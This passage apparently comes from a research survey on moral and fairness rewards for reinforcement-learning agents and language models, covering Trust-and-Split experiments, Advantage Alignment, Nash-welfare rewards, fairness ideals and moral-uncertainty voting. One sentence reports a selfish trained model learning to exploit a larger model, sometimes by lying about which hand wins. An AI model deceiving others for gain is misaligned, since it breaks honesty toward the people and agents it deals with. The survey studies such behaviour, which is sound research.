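*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) used payoff-based rewards with larger models and a game that involves conversation. In the game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other player values each coin at 1. They exchange messages, then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, each receives a share in proportion to their claim. Their combined payoff is highest if both are honest and the player who values the coins more gets them all.

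When models learned only from their own payoffs, all the model families tested became greedy, in this game and in two others. Many had cooperated more at the start. Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, with GRPO on the sum of both players' payoffs. They compared it with Advantage Alignment, a method that aims to make cooperation the other player's best response. The average payoffs per round, over eight training runs, were:

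| First and second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish and selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Utilitarian and utilitarian | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Utilitarian and selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and utilitarian | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The highest possible average is 50 each, so the utilitarian models shared the coins almost perfectly with each other. Selfish models exploited them, just as selfish Q-learners exploited utilitarian ones in the matrix games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reports the same weakness in a benchmark of existing models, where models that do better with copies of themselves lose more with other models.

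Advantage Alignment resembles an altruism weight that changes from round to round. In place of its usual advantage, agent i learns from

$$A_i^t + w_t\,A_j^t, \qquad w_t = b\,\gamma\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_i^k$$

where b is a positive constant. If recent rounds have gone better than expected for the agent, w_t is positive and it learns to help the other player. If they have gone worse, w_t is negative and it learns to do the opposite. The result is similar to tit for tat, and a selfish model trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment model learned to cooperate. A selfish model trained against the much larger GPT-OSS-120B instead learned to exploit it, sometimes by lying about which hand wins.

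Advantage Alignment provides this protection, but pairs trained with it earned about 17% less than utilitarian pairs, and two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. Training also requires access to the other player's advantages, though running the finished model doesn't.

A designer can also give a language model a fixed altruism weight without training it on a reward. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) does this by conditioning models on a Social Value Orientation, an approach the paper describes as new for language models in strategic interactions.

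### Fairness as a reward and as feedback

None of these studies trains a language model on inequity aversion or the payoff-ratio reward. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, come closest with a form of Nash welfare. They treat a conversation as a game between a user and a model and reward the model with

$$W = \sqrt{U L}$$

where U is the user's welfare and L the model's. They prefer this to a sum so that training can't ignore either side.

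Training a three-billion-parameter model this way raised W by 7.2% compared with the baselines. But L is a weighted score for answer quality, length and the form of the reasoning, not a payoff that the model earns in a dilemma. Zhu and colleagues chose the weights. They also tried reinforcement learning with a seven-billion-parameter model on a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, a bargaining game and a signalling game, but training didn't converge.

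Fairness measures can also help when they are not part of the objective. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, two frontier models wrote and revised programs that controlled ten agents in Cleanup, with the utilitarian goal of maximising the average reward. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received only this average after each attempt, its programs earned a total reward of 1.79 per step, with an equality score of 0.13. When it also received measures such as equality and how long the apples lasted, the total reward rose to 2.75 and equality to 0.54.

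This is probably because the average doesn't show what went wrong. It is low if too few agents clean, but also if too many do, because cleaning reduces an agent's reward in this version. A low equality score suggests that too many are cleaning, since the cleaners lose reward while others eat. The comparison includes only three runs per condition, and their results overlapped.

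## What payoff-based rewards leave out of the moral theories

Researchers have named these rewards after utilitarianism, altruism and fairness, but the formulas contain only payoffs, and those moral ideas involve more than payoffs.

### Payoffs and welfare

Utilitarians want to maximise well-being but disagree about what it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the classic utilitarians (Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick) thought pleasure was the only intrinsic good and pain the only intrinsic bad. Preference utilitarians count satisfied preferences instead. Game payoffs don't resolve this disagreement. A programmer chose to make an apple in Cleanup worth 1, and nobody thinks a small Q-table feels pleasure when it receives that reward.

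The choice of a theory of welfare can change which outcome is best. When a selfish agent exploits a pure altruist in the running example, their payoffs are 4 and 1, and the total of 5 is lower than the 6 from mutual cooperation. But if welfare means getting what one was trained to pursue, both agents have a welfare of 4, because the altruist was trained to maximise the other's payoff. The total is then 8, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation, so exploitation is best. Some preference utilitarians avoid such results by ignoring preferences about other people's lives.

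Which theory a formula expresses also depends on what the payoffs represent. Maximising the sum of logarithms, described earlier as a fairness objective, is utilitarian if payoffs are apples and welfare grows with the logarithm of the apples eaten. Shares of 3 and 2 apples then produce more total welfare than shares of 5 and 1, even though the harvest is smaller.

A defender can reply that the utilitarian reward formalises only one part of the theory, the impartial adding up of welfare. Utilitarians agree on that part whatever they think welfare is, and a designer can replace the payoffs with any measure of welfare. This is a good reply, but it means that the experiments show only what agents learn if payoffs measure welfare in comparable units. For an agent whose actions affect people, finding such a measure may be the hardest part of designing the reward.

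### Fairness and effort

Philosophers often judge fairness by what people need, what they deserve or what they are responsible for. Suppose that in a two-player game of Cleanup, agent A does all the cleaning while agent B stands still, and each then eats 45 apples. The payoff-ratio reward is 1, its maximum, and an inequity-averse agent receives no penalty, though many people would call the result unfair to A.

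Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, give names to the three ideals of fairness in Cappelen and colleagues' experiment: strict egalitarian for equal shares, libertarian for shares in proportion to output, and liberal egalitarian for shares that reflect effort but not talent. If cleaning is the only work that counts, the three ideals divide 90 apples between A and B as follows:

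| Situation | Strict egalitarian | Liberal egalitarian | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does all the cleaning | 45 and 45 | 90 and 0 | 90 and 0 |
| Both clean for equally long, but A's beam removes twice as much waste | 45 and 45 | 45 and 45 | 60 and 30 |

The payoff-ratio reward always favours the strict egalitarian split. In the first situation, it gives the split favoured by the other two ideals a score of 0. It also doesn't account for need, so 45 apples each counts as equal even if one agent needs 60.

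A designer could add the missing information. Cappelen and colleagues' model of a participant's utility is

$$u_i = a\,x_i - \frac{b}{2}\,(x_i-p_i)^2$$

where x_i is what the person receives, p_i is what they consider their fair share, and a and b are weights. (The original uses other letters.) A simulator can record who cleaned and calculate p_i from that. But the designer then has to define effort, and an agent might exploit the definition, for instance by firing its cleaning beam at clean water.

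Effort also matters less in some games. Capraro and colleagues note that the model reduces to inequity aversion when the money is a windfall. Harvest is close to this case because nobody works to grow the apples, although an agent that leaves apples unpicked might deserve some credit.

It is also unclear whether a trained agent can deserve anything, since it cleans only because it was trained to. The objection about desert is stronger when each agent works for a different person, because the person whose agent does the cleaning loses out.

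### Altruism as a motive

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* entry, people normally call behaviour altruistic when it is motivated by a desire to benefit someone else for that person's sake. An altruistic reward measures only what the other agent receives, so it leaves out this motive. Behaviour doesn't reveal the motive either, since in the Stag Hunt a selfish agent and an altruist both cooperate with a cooperator. In the running example, a patient selfish agent does best by cooperating with tit for tat.

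One reply is that "altruism" can also more broadly mean any behaviour that benefits others. The entry's example is a mother bear that risks her life to protect her cubs. Biologists likewise use the term for effects on reproduction, without implying anything about motives.

A defender can also argue that the altruism weight represents something like a motive, because the other agent's payoff counts in its own right, not as a means to a higher payoff later. The moral reward is a training signal, not a benefit that the agent receives in the game, so maximising it doesn't make the agent selfish, as critics might claim. Similarly, a person who wants to help a friend satisfies their own desire by helping, but this doesn't make them selfish.

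Training may not produce such a motive. The utilitarian language model trained by Tennant and colleagues, for example, had learned only a habit of cooperating, and it cooperated even in a game where defecting would have raised the total payoff.

### Cooperating because it seems right

Experiments on people raise a different doubt. In *Do the Right Thing*, Capraro and Rand (2018) asked 498 Americans to play a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player could keep 10 cents or give the other player 20. The participants also chose payments for themselves and two other people, either 13 cents each or 15 for themselves and 23 and 13 for the others. The instructions called the equal option "nice" for half of the participants and the unequal option "nice" for the other half.

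| Option described as nice | Chose the equal option | Cooperation rate of those who chose equal | Cooperation rate of those who chose unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 47.2% | 49.1% | 22.7% |
| Unequal, with a higher total | 5.6% | 14.5% | 36.3% |

If people cooperated because they valued equality, those who chose the equal option should have cooperated more under both descriptions, whereas if they valued a high total, those who chose the unequal option should have cooperated more under both. Instead, cooperators tended to choose whichever option the instructions called nice. Capraro and Rand conclude that people cooperate out of a general preference for doing what they think is right. The difference in the second row is uncertain (p = 0.09) because only about 14 people in that group chose the equal option.

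Tappin and Capraro (2018), in *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice*, pointed out two flaws in the design. The option with the higher total also paid the chooser more, and the experiments did not properly separate a preference for morality from a preference for taking action. Their refined test with 801 people again supported a moral preference, this time in the dictator game.

Capraro and colleagues list four patterns in human behaviour that no preference over payoffs can explain. One comes from an experiment by John List in which dictators had $10 and recipients had $5. About 70% of dictators gave something, most often $2.50. When List also allowed them to take $1 from the recipient, the most common choice was to give nothing, although only 20% took the dollar. Giving $2.50 leads to the same payoffs in both versions, and so does giving nothing, so someone who cares only about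 payoffs would prefer the same one of the two each time. The other three patterns are that some people tell the truth when lying would pay more, that some people who would give money in a dictator game avoid playing it if they can, and that wording affects choices.

The best reply is that a designer doesn't have to copy human psychology. A utilitarian can call it a mistake to choose differently because of the word "nice". This reply is weaker for inequity aversion, which is defended partly as a description of people.

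Moral preferences may also matter less in some games. *Preferences for efficiency, rather than preferences for morality, drive cooperation* (Capraro, Rodriguez-Lara and Ruiz-Martos, 2020) reports a similar experiment with a Stag Hunt and 436 participants. When the instructions called the equal option fair, 73% of those who nevertheless chose the higher total cooperated in the Stag Hunt, compared with 59% of the others. When the instructions called the higher total generous, there was no clear difference. This suggests that a preference for high totals contributes to cooperation, but the evidence is modest because the first difference was only just significant.

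Finally, a reward can depend on moves instead of payoffs, as Tennant and colleagues' kindness and deontological rewards do. The experiments on people therefore don't count against these rewards.

### The case for virtues

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) criticise both kinds of reward in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that rules written in advance fail in ambiguous or changing situations and don't instil lasting habits. They also argue that single rewards combine different moral considerations into one number, which hides conflicts between them and encourages agents to exploit flaws in the measure.

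They propose to treat ethics as a set of stable dispositions, as virtue ethics does. A designer would test an honest or fair agent by changing its partners or incentives and checking whether it stays honest or fair. Their plan has four parts:

- Agents learn from others whose behaviour is good but imperfect.
- Each moral value has its own reward, so that conflicts between values stay visible.
- A penalty keeps the agent's behaviour close to a virtuous template.
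- Designers draw on more ethical traditions, such as the Daoist idea of *wu-wei*, which could favour actions with small, reversible effects.

They also sketch an agent that first rules out forbidden actions and then chooses between a virtuous and a utilitarian policy depending on the context.

The third part, affinity-based reinforcement learning, is the most concrete. Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, had proposed using it to train agents in role-playing games with moral dilemmas. The agent maximises its expected reward minus k times the squared difference between its action probabilities and the template's (k is λ in Ghasemi and Crowley's notation). Suppose that the template cooperates 90% of the time. In the running example, cooperating always costs the agent 1, so the best probability of cooperating is

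$$q = 0.9 - \frac{1}{2k}$$

as long as this is not negative. With k = 5, the agent cooperates 80% of the time. If the cost of cooperating doubled, this would fall only to 70%, so the disposition is fairly stable. But the agent also cooperates 80% of the time with a partner that always defects, so it is almost as easy to exploit as a utilitarian agent.

The agent still maximises a single number, its reward minus a penalty. Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether virtue-based methods can avoid this, and suggest that it may be a limitation of standard reinforcement learning. Stenseke's earlier *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (2022) had the same feature. It gave agents neural networks that represented virtues, but the agents learned from a reward for "eudaimonia", or flourishing, that the designer had defined.

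Defenders of simple rewards can answer that an agent has to choose, so something has to settle conflicts between values. Separate rewards show which compromises are possible, but someone still has to pick one. A formula makes that choice in a way anyone can check. For example, a few lines of arithmetic show that the payoff-ratio reward can favour levelling down. The values in a virtuous template or an example to imitate are harder to inspect.

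Simple rewards also make theories easier to test and compare. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, found that research teams rarely used the same test environments and generally compared ethical agents with agents that had no ethics rather than with agents based on other theories. Tennant and colleagues' tournament, by contrast, compared six rewards on the same payoffs. Ghasemi and Crowley's proposal has no experiments yet. But an agent trained on a transparent formula isn't necessarily transparent itself, so the tests they propose, with new partners and incentives, would be just as useful for agents trained on simple rewards.

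### Combining theories without a common scale

A designer who is unsure which moral theory is right may want an agent to take several into account. The obvious method is to multiply each theory's reward by the designer's credence, or degree of belief, in that theory and add them up. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that the outcome then depends on the scales of the rewards.

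The running example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose that an agent faces a defector and that the designer has a credence of 0.5 in both the utilitarian and the equality reward:

| Utilitarian reward | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of payoffs | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.7 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 |
| Mean of payoffs | 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.45 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |

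The agent cooperates if the designer uses the sum and defects if the designer uses the mean, although both express the same utilitarian theory.

Ecoffet and Lehman want each theory's influence to depend on its credence, not on the scale of its scores. In their first method, Nash voting, each theory has a sub-agent that votes for or against actions, and all sub-agents have the same budget of votes. Votes count in proportion to the theory's credence, and each sub-agent learns to vote to maximise its own theory's score.

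They tested this on grid-world versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one person. Because there was only one decision to make, each sub-agent spent its whole budget on its favourite action, so the theory with the higher credence always won, however many lives were at stake. Nash voting also never chose a compromise that was neither sub-agent's favourite.

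Their second method, variance voting, puts the theories on a common scale. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

where C_i is the credence in theory i, Q_i is the total future reward it assigns to an action, μ_i is the average of Q_i over all actions in that state, and σ_i measures how much Q_i typically varies between actions. This method took account of the stakes and found compromises. In the example above, the sum and the mean would give the same result.

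However, adding an option that no theory recommends can change the decision. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, which utilitarianism scored at −300 and a duty-based theory at −10. Suppose there are always five people on the track. Without the doomsday action, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. By their formula, adding the action raises that threshold to about 89%. The utilitarian scores vary much more with the new action, so the difference between one death and five counts for less. Nash voting doesn't have this problem. By Arrow's theorem, a deterministic voting method can't both ignore irrelevant options and always respect unanimous preferences, unless one theory determines every decision.

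A common scale doesn't solve everything. In an example from Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, a firefighting robot has to choose between a room where one person has collapsed and a room where there is a 50% chance that four people are trapped. Its credence is 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in a duty-based theory:

| Room | Utilitarian score | Duty-based score | Weighted sum |
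|---|---|---|---|
| Perhaps four people | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| One person | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot saves the one person because the duty-based theory's scores are so large. Szabo and colleagues call this fanaticism and suggest either leaving out extreme scores before averaging or using the credence-weighted median, which they prove is never fanatical by their definition. In this example, the median is the utilitarian score, so the robot goes to the other room. But with two theories, the median always follows the one with the higher credence, however much is at stake for the other, as Nash voting did in the simple trolley problem.

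Variance voting rescales large numbers, while Szabo and colleagues think that large numbers can reflect how strongly a theory forbids something and should not simply be rescaled.

The planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) represents the situation in each theory's own terms, for example with numbers for utilitarianism and duties for deontology, rather than reducing the theories to comparable numbers. It compares plans by evaluating each decision in hindsight from each possible outcome. The test case is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

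Credences may also depend on the situation. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that an agent should give utilitarianism less weight when it can't predict an action's consequences reliably. The weights can then differ between actions, so the agent may choose an action that scores lower under every theory. Suppose that cleaning the river scores 10 and eating apples scores 9 under utilitarianism, while they score 2 and 1 under a duty-based theory. If the effects of cleaning are harder to predict, utilitarianism might have a weight of 0.1 for cleaning and 0.5 for eating, with the remaining weight on the duty-based theory. Cleaning then scores 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and eating scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, so the agent eats.

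Szabo and Modgil don't consider this necessarily a flaw, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. A utilitarian could object that an action's expected value already accounts for uncertainty about its consequences, so lowering the theory's weight as well counts that uncertainty twice.
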